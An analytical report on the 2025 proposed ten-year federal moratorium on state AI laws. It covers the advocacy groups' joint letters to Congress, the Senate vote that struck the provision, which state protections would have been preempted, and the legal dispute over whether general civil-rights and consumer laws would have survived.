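# Consumer, civil-rights and AI ethics groups against the moratorium on state AI laws

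## What was the state AI moratorium, and which groups wrote to Congress against it?

The state AI moratorium was a provision of the 2025 US federal budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025, and the Senate removed it on July 1. Between mid-May and the end of June, consumer, privacy, civil-rights and AI ethics organizations sent Congress a series of joint letters asking it to remove the provision, several with more than 130 signatories. Unions, artists' associations and child-safety campaigners also signed.

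The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can override state laws on matters within its power. This is called preemption, and Congress often does it by replacing state rules with a national one. Under the moratorium, state AI laws would have remained in place but been unenforceable, with no federal rules to replace them, a gap the groups repeatedly raised.

The moratorium in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* provided that, for ten years, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" its own rules "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, tools that run on AI, or automated decision systems. The last term covers software whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The bill listed exceptions, including one for certain generally applicable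 laws (laws that do not single out AI), but supporters and opponents disagreed about how much state law the exceptions would preserve.

### Seven weeks in Congress

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text of the moratorium on May 11. The committee advanced it on May 14 after an amendment to remove it failed, as Tech Policy Press reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. The full House passed the bill on May 22, 215 to 214. By then the drafters had changed the ban to cover systems "entered into interstate commerce" and to spare state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

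The moratorium was harder to pass in the Senate. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority, and the Senate's Byrd rule keeps unrelated policy out of such bills. A flat ban on enforcing state laws is difficult to present as a budget item, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a version on June 5 that made federal broadband money conditional on the pause. On June 21 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that this version complied with the Byrd rule, according to CFO Dive.

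At the end of June, Cruz struck a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the provision's most vocal Republican critic. It would have shortened the pause from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing general laws on matters such as child online safety and a person's voice or likeness, provided those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn backed out about a day later, on the evening of June 30, and Cruz withdrew the compromise within a few hours. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, then offered an amendment to strike the whole section. The Senate adopted it by 99 to 1, which the Congressional Record (2025) lists as Rollcall Vote No. 363. The floor log of the Senate Press Gallery (2025) records the result at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against. President Trump signed the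 rest of the bill on July 4.

The moratorium had more support in the Senate than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike it. Minutes earlier, he had told the Senate that the compromise would have passed easily if Blackburn's side had not withdrawn, and he had suggested a voice vote because many colleagues would rather not go on record. The 99 votes are better evidence that a deal had collapsed than of how many senators objected to preempting state AI laws.

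### The broadband condition

The money belonged to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, a fund of about $42.5 billion that pays states to extend internet service. The June 5 text added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and made a pause in AI regulation a condition of eligibility, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). It also let the Commerce Department "deobligate" grants, or take back money it had already committed, when a state failed to comply. The department had by then committed the whole fund to the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). That power therefore seemed to cover a sum about 85 times larger than the new money.

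Cruz and Cantwell spent the rest of June arguing over whether it did. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reports that Cruz revised the text on June 25, relabeled the pause "voluntary" and "temporary", and denied that it affected existing grants. Cantwell replied that the new language still held $42 billion hostage. Encode AI (2025), a youth-founded advocacy group, accepted that the revision tied the condition to the new $500 million, but argued that a state taking any of that money would put its entire BEAD grant at risk.

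The wording of the Cruz-Blackburn amendment supports Encode on this point. If a state accepted some of the $500 million and then broke the pause, the department could deobligate "grant funds awarded to an eligible entity," and the clause did not limit this to the new money. A state that turned down the $500 million faced no condition. A court might have read the power more narrowly, but a governor deciding whether to apply could hardly have relied on that.

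The civil-rights groups objected to making states choose between broadband money and AI rules. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an umbrella body for over 240 national groups, told senators that the Senate version "presents a false choice that no member of Congress should accept". A state can both run cable to a rural county and test facial recognition for accuracy, and the federal government had already promised the broadband money. The groups also had reason to resent the trade because they saw broadband funding as a way to connect historically excluded communities and state AI rules as a way to protect the same communities from biased software.

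The argument fitted the June 5 text well but the later text less well. On the eve of the vote, The Leadership Conference still warned in *Leadership Conference Urges Senators to Vote “YES” on Cantwell-Blackburn Amendment 2814* that all states receiving BEAD funds would have to give up their authority over AI or lose billions. Encode's reading, that only states taking the new money were at risk, was more careful.

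### Six letters

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organized the first letter, dated May 19 and addressed to House leaders and members of Congress. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), 141 organizations asked Congress to reject the provision. They called it a "total immunity provision" and said it would let a company deliberately design a harmful algorithm without being held accountable. They also argued that without state transparency rules, regulators often could not see enough of an AI system to enforce even ordinary negligence or antidiscrimination law. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about other parts of the budget bill.

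Two days later, a coalition of 77 groups wrote to congressional leaders about children. Common Sense Media, which rates films, apps and games for families, convened the coalition with Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. According to Common Sense Media (2025), the letter warned that the ban would block bills on sexualized AI companions, social media recommendation algorithms and whistleblower protections.

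The Leadership Conference's June 12 letter to senators had 60 signatories. They asked senators to remove the ban from the bill "no matter how it appears" and said that edits could not fix it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP signed, though neither had signed the May 19 letter. Two internet access organizations, the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society and the National Digital Inclusion Alliance, also signed now that Cruz had linked the ban to broadband.

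Demand Progress wrote again on June 25, this time to the Senate, with almost the same signatories as in May and one notable addition, the Center for American Progress Action Fund. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) calls the BEAD condition "budgetary blackmail" and rules out any compromise: "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable". (The same group gathered more than 250 organizations for a letter against a second attempt that November, as Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress Don’t Ban State AI Laws* records.)

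The child-safety coalition wrote again on June 27, with more than 140 groups signing a letter to the leaders of both chambers. Three days later, Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, led more than 130 organizations in a final letter to the Senate. They opposed the Cruz-Blackburn text, which they said would freeze child-safety laws and protections for artists. MacKenzie repeated the charge on the day of the vote in *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*.

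The table shows the positions of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy research and advocacy group in Washington, and Consumer Reports, the product-testing organization. They are two of the best-known groups in the campaign.

| Date (2025) | Conveners | Addressed to | Signatories | EPIC | Consumer Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Demand Progress | House leaders, members of Congress | 141 | Signed | Did not sign |
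| May 21 | Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | Congressional leaders | 77 | Announcement names conveners only | Announcement names conveners only |
| June 12 | The Leadership Conference | Senators | 60 | Signed | Did not sign |
| June 25 | Demand Progress | Senate leaders and members | More than 140 | Signed | Did not sign |
| June 27 | Encode AI, Common Sense Media, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | Leaders of both chambers | More than 140 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
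| June 30 | Common Sense Media, Encode, Young People's Alliance, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Senate leaders and members | More than 130 | Did not sign | Signed |

Consumer Reports issued its own statement against the House text in May, well before June 30. In June it helped run a petition that over 60,000 people signed, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025).

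The letters' signatory counts can't be added to get a total number of groups, because many groups signed more than one letter. The June 25 list repeats almost all of the May 19 list, and 27 of the 60 names on the June 12 letter had already appeared in May. The Consumer Federation of America signed at least four of the six letters.

### What each kind of group stressed

Consumer organizations worried most about companies' decisions about people's money and homes. Consumer Reports cited its own 2024 survey of 2,022 American adults, in which majorities were uncomfortable with AI judging loan applicants, prospective tenants and job interviews. Privacy groups distrusted the promise of later federal action. Alan Butler, the director of EPIC (2025), predicted that developers would keep building and then tell Congress that their systems were too complex to regulate. The civil-rights groups concentrated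 on algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system treats a legally protected group worse without justification. In their June letter, they noted that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by facial recognition were Black.

Research organizations concerned with AI ethics, such as the Distributed AI Research Institute and Data & Society, signed both Demand Progress letters. Of the letters' arguments, the one about transparency is closest to these organizations' own work. Unions representing teachers, nurses, service workers and Google employees also signed both letters, which list hiring first among the areas that AI now shapes. Musicians' and performers' groups were concerned about the copying of voices and likenesses, which Tennessee had recently outlawed. Child-safety organizations were mainly concerned about chatbots that hold sexual conversations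 with minors or encourage self-harm, and about fake nude images of classmates.

The signers on the June 30 list went well beyond the usual progressive coalition. Along with the NAACP and Greenpeace USA, they included conservative or family-oriented groups such as the Center for Arizona Policy, the Institute for Family Studies, the Center for Family and Human Rights and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Most signers were small organizations working against child abuse, trafficking and online harm.

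### How much the letters counted

On June 28 Blackburn, the senator who mattered most, shared the child-safety coalition's letter and said of the organizations behind it, "We must stand with them", Encode reported. She then made her deal with Cruz, so that letter alone had not settled her position. What happened after the deal is stronger evidence of the groups' influence. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), groups attacked the new text as a loophole that would strip Tennessee of its protections for children and artists, and Blackburn abandoned it. She said the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. Axios also credits the groups with the warning about the full BEAD fund, which brought closer scrutiny from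 the parliamentarian.

Accounts differ on who defeated the moratorium. Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025) describes a campaign by Republican governors, lawmakers, think tanks and activists, one of whom, Mike Davis, texted Trump to urge neutrality. It mentions child-safety groups and technology watchdogs only briefly. On the Senate floor, Blackburn cited concerns from governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members, but did not mention advocacy groups. Forty state attorneys general had objected, according to Cantwell's statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025). Cruz blamed the left, naming among others Randi Weingarten, whose teachers' union had signed at least four of the letters. In The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate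 strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credited pressure from a wide range of advocacy groups, but his organization was one of them.

The groups also contributed to some of the objections from state officials. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* acknowledges that Encode, Common Sense Media and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to organize a letter from state lawmakers in all 50 states.

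Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so even with every Democrat opposed, striking the provision needed at least four Republican votes. A letter from Demand Progress or the Leadership Conference was unlikely to win those votes, since Cruz could dismiss most of the signatories as political opponents. The child-safety letters probably did more, because conservative family groups were among the signatories and a Republican senator circulated one of the letters.

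## Which existing state protections did the groups say would be lost?

The joint letters named few laws. In May, Demand Progress and its co-signatories warned that preemption would invalidate "key state laws" without naming any. In June, the Leadership Conference cited the Colorado AI Act, facial-recognition rules in three states and political-advertising rules in three. Most of the detail came from documents that individual opponents published while the Senate was considering the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had signed the May letter, rated 16 enacted laws by how likely the moratorium was to block them. Public Citizen, a consumer group that had also signed, published a longer list, and Senator Cantwell issued a summary by type of law.

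The laws fall into four categories: anti-discrimination rules, algorithmic accountability laws (which make companies test, audit, disclose or explain their systems), rules on deepfakes (AI-made images, video or sound that pass for a real person), and privacy rights. The groups' case was strongest for laws that specifically named AI, and weaker the more general the law was.

### Sixteen laws, rated

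*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) checks what enacted laws in five policy areas do against the wording of the House bill and the June 5 Senate text, and rates preemption of each law as likely, possible or unlikely. The paper does not explain how Haykel chose the laws, give probabilities for the ratings or cite court decisions on similar wording. The ratings are one opponent's legal judgment, though a fairly careful one. Haykel concedes that a single national rule could spare small companies high compliance costs, and notes the main doubts about individual ratings.

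| Law | What it does | Rating | Main reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | Bars discriminatory AI in employment | Likely | Restricts AI use and requires notice |
| Illinois HB 2557 | Requires notice and consent before AI assesses a video interview | Likely | Limits how employers use AI |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Requires care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Likely | Creates liability specific to AI |
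| Utah SB 149 | Requires some businesses to disclose generative AI to consumers | Likely | Requires disclosure and creates liability |
| California SB 942 | Requires labels and detection tools for AI-made media | Likely | Requires disclosure |
| California AB 2013 | Requires developers to describe their training data | Likely | Requires disclosure |
| Texas HB 4 | Lets consumers opt out of profiling | Possible | AI is only a small part of a privacy law |
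| Maine LD 1585 | Restricts facial surveillance by public bodies | Possible | May count as a general rule on facial recognition |
| New York SB 7694A | Restricts addictive feeds for minors | Possible | Feeds may fit the bill's definitions |
| Connecticut SB 3 | Limits profiling and targeted ads for minors | Possible | Probably not an intended target |
| Utah SB 194 | Bans autoplay and endless scrolling for minors | Possible | Probably not an intended target |
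| Wisconsin AB 664 | Requires labels on AI-made political ads | Possible | May regulate AI's output, not AI itself |
| Virginia HB 2124 | Punishes deepfake fraud and defamation, and lets victims sue | Possible | The House text spared the criminal part |
| Tennessee SB 2096 (ELVIS Act) | Protects a person's voice and likeness | Possible | Amends an older, general statute |
| California SB 896 | Sets rules for state agencies' generative AI | Unlikely | No clear link to interstate commerce |
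| New Hampshire HB 1688 | Limits state agencies' use of AI | Unlikely | No clear link to interstate commerce |

*The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the moratorium and has received money from Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network. But Haykel does not seem to have inflated the ratings. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025), a trade analysis for people who follow state legislation, says the moratorium would "almost certainly" prohibit profiling opt-outs, while Haykel calls this only "possible". MultiState also considers rules on political deepfakes, digital replicas and children's social media feeds likely to be blocked.

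There was less disagreement about the laws at the top of the table. Even *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, accepts that the moratorium would probably cover, at a minimum, state laws that set standards for AI design or documentation or impose liability specifically on AI systems. R Street adds that courts might read ambiguous wording narrowly, because they generally presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law.

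Four of the six laws rated "likely" had not taken effect when the Senate voted, so losing them would have meant that their protections never began. Illinois HB 3773 and the two California laws were due to start in January 2026, and Colorado's in February.

### Discrimination in hiring

Illinois HB 3773 amends the state's Human Rights Act to make it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of" discriminating against a protected class in recruitment, promotion, discipline or dismissal, according to Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024). Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for these purposes. The law forbids employers to use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected class, so an employer could break it by using a program that marks down applicants from certain neighborhoods, even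 if the program never records anyone's race. The rules cover small businesses because the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* defines an employer as anyone with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year.

The law explicitly restricts the use of AI and requires disclosure, so the moratorium would very likely have applied to it. The older parts of the Human Rights Act already prohibited discrimination in hiring, with or without software, and supporters of the moratorium expected general rules like that to survive. But those parts contain no obvious substitute for the duty to notify. An employee who does not know that software made a recommendation has little reason to suspect that it was biased.

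### Audits and accuracy tests

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the broadest law at stake, and The Leadership Conference told senators that the moratorium would make it unenforceable. The Act covers "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in consequential decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies that develop or deploy these systems must use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines in terms of "unlawful differential treatment or impact".

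A company can earn a presumption that it took reasonable care by following a set of steps, which Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists. Developers must give their customers the information needed to assess a system's impact, and must report known discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days. Deployers must carry out an impact assessment, review each system every year and tell consumers when it is a substantial factor in a decision about them. A person who receives an adverse decision can correct wrong data and appeal, to a human reviewer where that is technically feasible. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a freeze on state enforcement would have left nobody to apply it. (A federal court blocked enforcement anyway in April 2026, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) recounts, and Colorado replaced the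 Act later that year.)

New York City's Local Law 144 may be the clearest case of a protection that would be lost, though neither the May 19 nor the June 12 letter mentions it. The law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool in the city unless they have arranged a bias audit and given the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must repeat the audit each year, according to Fisher Phillips. The city defines such a tool as a "computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The moratorium defined an automated decision system in nearly the same words, and it applied to cities as well as states.

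It is less clear how much New Yorkers would have lost in practice. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews.

The Leadership Conference was more tentative about facial recognition. It wrote that a "broad reading" of the bill could stop Colorado, Washington and Virginia from enforcing laws that require independent testing or accuracy standards. The caution was sensible because these laws mainly govern police and other public bodies, and it was disputed whether the moratorium covered a government's rules for itself. The signatories also did not regard all three laws as models. The title of one article in their footnotes says Virginia's bill gives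 local police "too much leeway".

### Deepfakes

Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* reports that more than half of the states have laws on digital replicas and other deepfakes. The best known is Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which extends people's control over the commercial use of their identity to their voice, real or simulated.

Opponents of the moratorium disagreed about how exposed the ELVIS Act was. Public Citizen's *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium* describes it as "voided". Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, says only that the moratorium could preempt it. Haykel explains that the answer is uncertain because a court could look at the 2024 amendment alone, which responds to AI, or at the whole Tennessee statute on likeness, which long predates it. The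 second approach would favor Tennessee, as would the fact that a human impressionist can also simulate a voice. EPIC (2025) objected that the Cruz-Blackburn compromise still left the ELVIS Act open to challenge under its "undue or disproportionate burden" test.

On sexual deepfakes, the groups worried mainly about losing civil laws, because the House text exempted criminal penalties. Haykel notes that the June 5 Senate text did not exempt them. Cantwell's examples include a Washington law that lets people sue over fabricated intimate images and a California law that makes social media platforms offer a way to report sexual deepfakes and remove those that qualify. Cantwell admits that the Washington law might survive as content-neutral.

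The Leadership Conference also cited Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico, which require campaigns to disclose AI in their political ads. Cantwell added Montana, where a candidate can sue over an undisclosed deepfake circulated within 60 days of an election, and Arizona, which imposes civil penalties within 90 days. Haykel rates preemption of a similar Wisconsin law as only "possible", because the law regulates what AI produces and not the AI system itself. The bill did not address that distinction, and a court could have ruled either way.

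### Privacy

The privacy rights in question concern profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their finances, health or reliability. Texas HB 4 lets consumers opt out of solely automated profiling that is used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Cantwell lists 17 states with a right to opt out of profiling, including Tennessee, Kentucky and Indiana.

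California voters had directed the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules that would let people opt out of automated decision-making technology and see how it had processed their information. In *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), the agency and six state attorneys general told Senate leaders that the moratorium would undermine years of this work. The agency was still developing the rules in June 2025, so these protections, too, were not yet in force.

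The civil-rights groups overstated their case on privacy. The Leadership Conference warned that the moratorium could "completely eliminate consumer privacy laws". Cantwell, who opposed the moratorium just as firmly, thought it was unlikely to preempt those laws entirely and expected it to block only their AI provisions. MultiState agrees. Texans would probably have lost the right to refuse profiling but kept the right to see, correct and delete their personal data.

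Illinois's biometric privacy law is a weaker example still. The 2008 law requires private companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue companies that don't. Branch's *Stop AI Preemption Fact Sheet* lists bans on storing facial-recognition data without consent among the protections that the moratorium "will invalidate". But the Illinois law regulates the collection of data, however a company later uses it, and does not single out AI, so Illinois would have had a good argument that the law was generally applicable.

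### Rules for government's own use of AI

Opponents disagreed most sharply over whether the moratorium would block laws governing how state agencies use AI. Public Citizen marked as "blocked" a Kentucky law that requires the government to disclose when it uses AI in decisions that affect a person's life. Haykel thought similar laws in California and New Hampshire were unlikely to be affected, and MultiState also expected guidance for state agencies to stay in effect.

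Haykel relies on the phrase "entered into interstate commerce", which probably does not cover an agency's internal use of AI. On Cantwell's reading, however, a state could still govern AI it had developed itself but not the commercial products it bought, so New Hampshire's law was at risk.

The bill's grammar gives Cantwell's reading some support. The phrase describes the AI systems, not the activity a state regulates. Agencies buy much of their software, and a program that a vendor sells across the country has plainly entered interstate commerce. Still, it would have been odd for Congress to stop a state from instructing its own employees, and a governor could probably have issued the same instructions without a statute. Public Citizen's unqualified "blocked" was stronger than the text could support, though Haykel's "unlikely" was a little too confident.

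Public Citizen does the same in its list of just over 200 entries. In its announcement, the group calls the analysis preliminary and says that laws "could" be wiped out, but then describes individual laws as "invalidated", "preempted" or "all gone". Some of the entries were sound. For example, North Dakota's requirement that a human review health insurers' prior-authorization decisions is close to the insurance rules that MultiState thought almost certain to be lost. Haykel's 16 ratings were a better guide to which laws were most at risk.

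### The evidence of harm

The groups also had to show that these laws addressed real problems, and their best evidence concerned facial recognition. The Leadership Conference cited seven known police misidentifications, most of them of Black people, and 2019 tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory. The tests found that facial-recognition algorithms produced significantly more false matches for Black and East Asian people than for white people. The seven cases cannot show how often police make such mistakes, but the tests show that the risk is systematic and that testing can detect it.

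The evidence on tenant screening and public benefits is less independent. The letter relies on a 2024 paper by TechEquity, which had signed the May letter, for its claim that software had unfairly recommended excluding qualified Black and Latino renters. It relies on an essay co-written by Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, for its claim that automated systems had cut disabled people off from public benefits. The Center signed both letters. A skeptical senator would have wanted sources outside the coalition, although these ties don't make either claim wrong.

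The May letter's footnotes are more uneven. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and supported the moratorium, objected to them. Demand Progress and its co-signatories wrote of "many documented cases" of AI holding sexual conversations with minors and encouraging them to harm themselves or others. They cited a PCMag article about Meta's AI being capable of such conversations and an NPR report on a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. A capability and a set of allegations are good reasons for concern, but they don't amount to many documented cases. None of the three child-safety laws that Haykel rated deals with chatbots, so this evidence is more relevant to laws that states might pass than to laws they would lose.

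The health care citation is the weakest. The signatories wrote of "AI programs making healthcare decisions that have led to adverse and biased outcomes" and cited Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), a news story about an experiment. The experiment, reported in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023), asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states to judge from written cases whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. Each participant saw two cases without AI and six with a model's prediction, and three of those predictions were deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see an explanation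 with each prediction and 231 to see none, according to The Hospitalist.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to 61.7%. Explanations showing that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features barely helped, leaving accuracy 9.1 points below the level without AI.

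The AI in the experiment made no health care decisions, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and the researchers had built in the bias themselves. The experiment shows that a biased tool can mislead trained people, but it does not show that biased outcomes have occurred in hospitals. If clinicians cannot spot a biased model even when they see its reasoning, state laws that require testing before use look more valuable than those that only require disclosure.

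The signatories also wrote that attorneys general in seven named states had shown interest in enforcing their own states' laws, and that the moratorium would bar such enforcement. Texas fits, since its attorney general had opened investigations into Character.AI and other platforms. For Alabama, however, the signatories cited a request that Congress ban the Chinese AI service DeepSeek from government devices, and for Pennsylvania, an appeal to federal authorities about AI in marketing calls. For the other four states, they cited guidance documents, largely about how existing law applies to AI, and the bill's exceptions were supposed to protect existing general law.

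On deepfakes, Chilson pointed out that the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act already covers intimate images. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, the date on the letter. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims would therefore still have had some federal protection under the moratorium. But the Act does not give them a right to sue the person who made or spread the images, and it does not cover political deepfakes or cloned singing voices. It left those matters to state laws like Washington's and Tennessee's.

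## Would general civil-rights, consumer and privacy laws have stayed in force?

Both sides largely agreed that the moratorium would stop states from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI. The main legal dispute was about laws that don't mention AI, such as a ban on housing discrimination, a rule against deceptive advertising, or the duty not to injure people through carelessness. Supporters said the bill expressly exempted these laws. Many of the groups said that it did not, or that courts would need years to decide. Most general laws would probably have survived, but the bill was drafted poorly enough that companies could have seriously challenged them.

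### The ban and its exceptions

The ban that the U.S. House of Representatives passed covered any state law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It defined an AI system as any tool, hardware or data system that runs even partly on AI. Automated decision systems also included software that used statistical modeling or "data analytics" instead of AI, if it issued a "simplified output", such as a score, that materially influenced or replaced a human decision.

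A state could still enforce a law that met three conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to ease the use of AI, either by removing legal obstacles or by streamlining procedures such as permits and procurement.
- It placed no substantive requirement on AI, including civil liability, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated non-AI systems with "comparable functions" in the same manner.
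- It charged no fee and required no bond, unless the charge was reasonable, reflected costs and treated AI like comparable systems.

The House text joined these conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all of them to be exempt. The text exempted criminal provisions separately, whether or not they met these conditions.

### Why the groups thought general laws were at risk

Brody (2025) gave the fullest version of the groups' argument in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*. David Brody is a civil-rights and technology lawyer, and The Leadership Conference cited his article in its June letter. Cody Venzke, a senior policy counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union, made a similar argument in a comment that Hendrix (2025) included in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*.

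Their argument starts with the verb "regulate", which Black's Law Dictionary defines as "control". Venzke pointed out that a law can regulate something without singling it out. A speed limit, for example, controls cars, trucks and scooters alike. In the same way, a privacy or consumer-protection law regulates an AI system whenever someone applies the law to it.

Brody also argued that the definition of an automated decision system covered "any meaningful use of a computer", because nearly everything a computer does with data could count as "data analytics" and nearly anything it displays could count as a "simplified output". This goes somewhat too far, because the output must also influence or replace a human decision, which software that plays a film or stores a document does not do. But software that scores, ranks, flags or prices people meets that requirement, and civil-rights and consumer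 law often deals with such software. Even Chilson, who supported the moratorium, accepted that its definition of AI was arguably broad enough to include advanced spreadsheets and databases.

If general laws fell within the ban, they needed an exception to stay in force. One exception joined its conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all of them. A typical civil-rights law treats AI like any other technology and charges no fee, but legislatures did not pass it to ease the use of AI, so it would have failed the condition about purpose. The exception for criminal provisions would not have helped much, since states and private plaintiffs usually enforce these laws through civil suits.

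Justin Brookman, the director of technology policy at Consumer Reports, raised another problem that would have remained even if a court had disregarded the "and". A general law had to treat AI in the same manner as non-AI systems with comparable functions, but some uses of AI have no non-AI equivalent. Brookman's examples were realistic deepfakes, autonomous driving, facial recognition and the automated screening of thousands of job applicants. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, adds that AI usually replaces a human being rather than another technology. The bill compared AI only with other "models and systems", so it was unclear whether a human doing the same job counted.

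Brody also argued that the ban would stop private lawsuits as well as cases brought by state officials, because a state court that applies state law is enforcing it. Brody relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 defamation case in which the Supreme Court applied constitutional limits to a suit between private parties. That case is only an analogy, because it did not interpret the word "enforce" in a statute. The bill's wording is better evidence for Brody's view, since it lists "civil liability" among the requirements that states could not impose on AI.

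### The supporters' reply

Chilson thought the breadth of the definitions mattered little, because the moratorium's only test was whether a law singled out AI. Chilson believed the bill's drafters clearly did not intend to block general-purpose laws, though there might be "some edge cases". *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Lichfield, 2025) quotes a less cautious claim Chilson made elsewhere, that civil-rights laws, privacy laws and many other safeguards were "completely unaffected".

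Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, and Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, noted in the R Street Institute's guide to the moratorium that its exceptions explicitly mention generally applicable laws. They expected broad privacy statutes such as California's to stay enforceable, except for any provisions that imposed special duties on AI. They added that if "regulating" was ambiguous, a court could apply the presumption against preemption and limit the ban to laws about AI.

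The bill did not define "regulating", and Frazier and Thierer called it a "key question" whether the word included general laws that affect AI only incidentally. They also acknowledged a debate over whether the presumption applies when Congress expressly displaces state law, as the bill would have done.

Thierer and Frazier both quoted 2024 advice from the Massachusetts attorney general's office that existing consumer-protection and antidiscrimination laws apply to AI as they would in any other context. This evidence works against them because it supports the premise of Venzke's argument, that general laws already control AI systems. The advice also doesn't show that a state could have kept enforcing those laws under the moratorium.

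### "And" or "or"?

The supporters have a better argument from the structure of the exceptions. Hardly any law is both generally applicable and primarily intended to ease the use of AI. If a law had to be both to be exempt, the words about generally applicable laws would have had almost no effect, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless. Some opponents of the moratorium also read those words as exempting general laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) lists generally applicable laws among the House bill's "narrow exceptions". Jake Karr of New York University's technology law clinic called the section a bad law but thought it seemed to spare general laws.

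Venzke replied that courts would follow the plain meaning of the text, whatever its supporters said in committee. The drafting history gives that argument some support. The committee's version had four conditions, two of them about a law's purpose, all joined by "and". Before the House voted, the drafters merged the two purpose conditions into one, joined by "or", but kept the other "and". They also gave criminal provisions a separate exception, and could easily have done the same for general laws.

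Brody pointed out that changing "and" to "or" would not have fixed the text either. The fee condition alone would then have been enough for exemption, so a state could have banned all use of AI in hiring and enforced the ban, provided it charged no fee. R Street's guide has this flaw because it lists the fee condition as a separate route to exemption.

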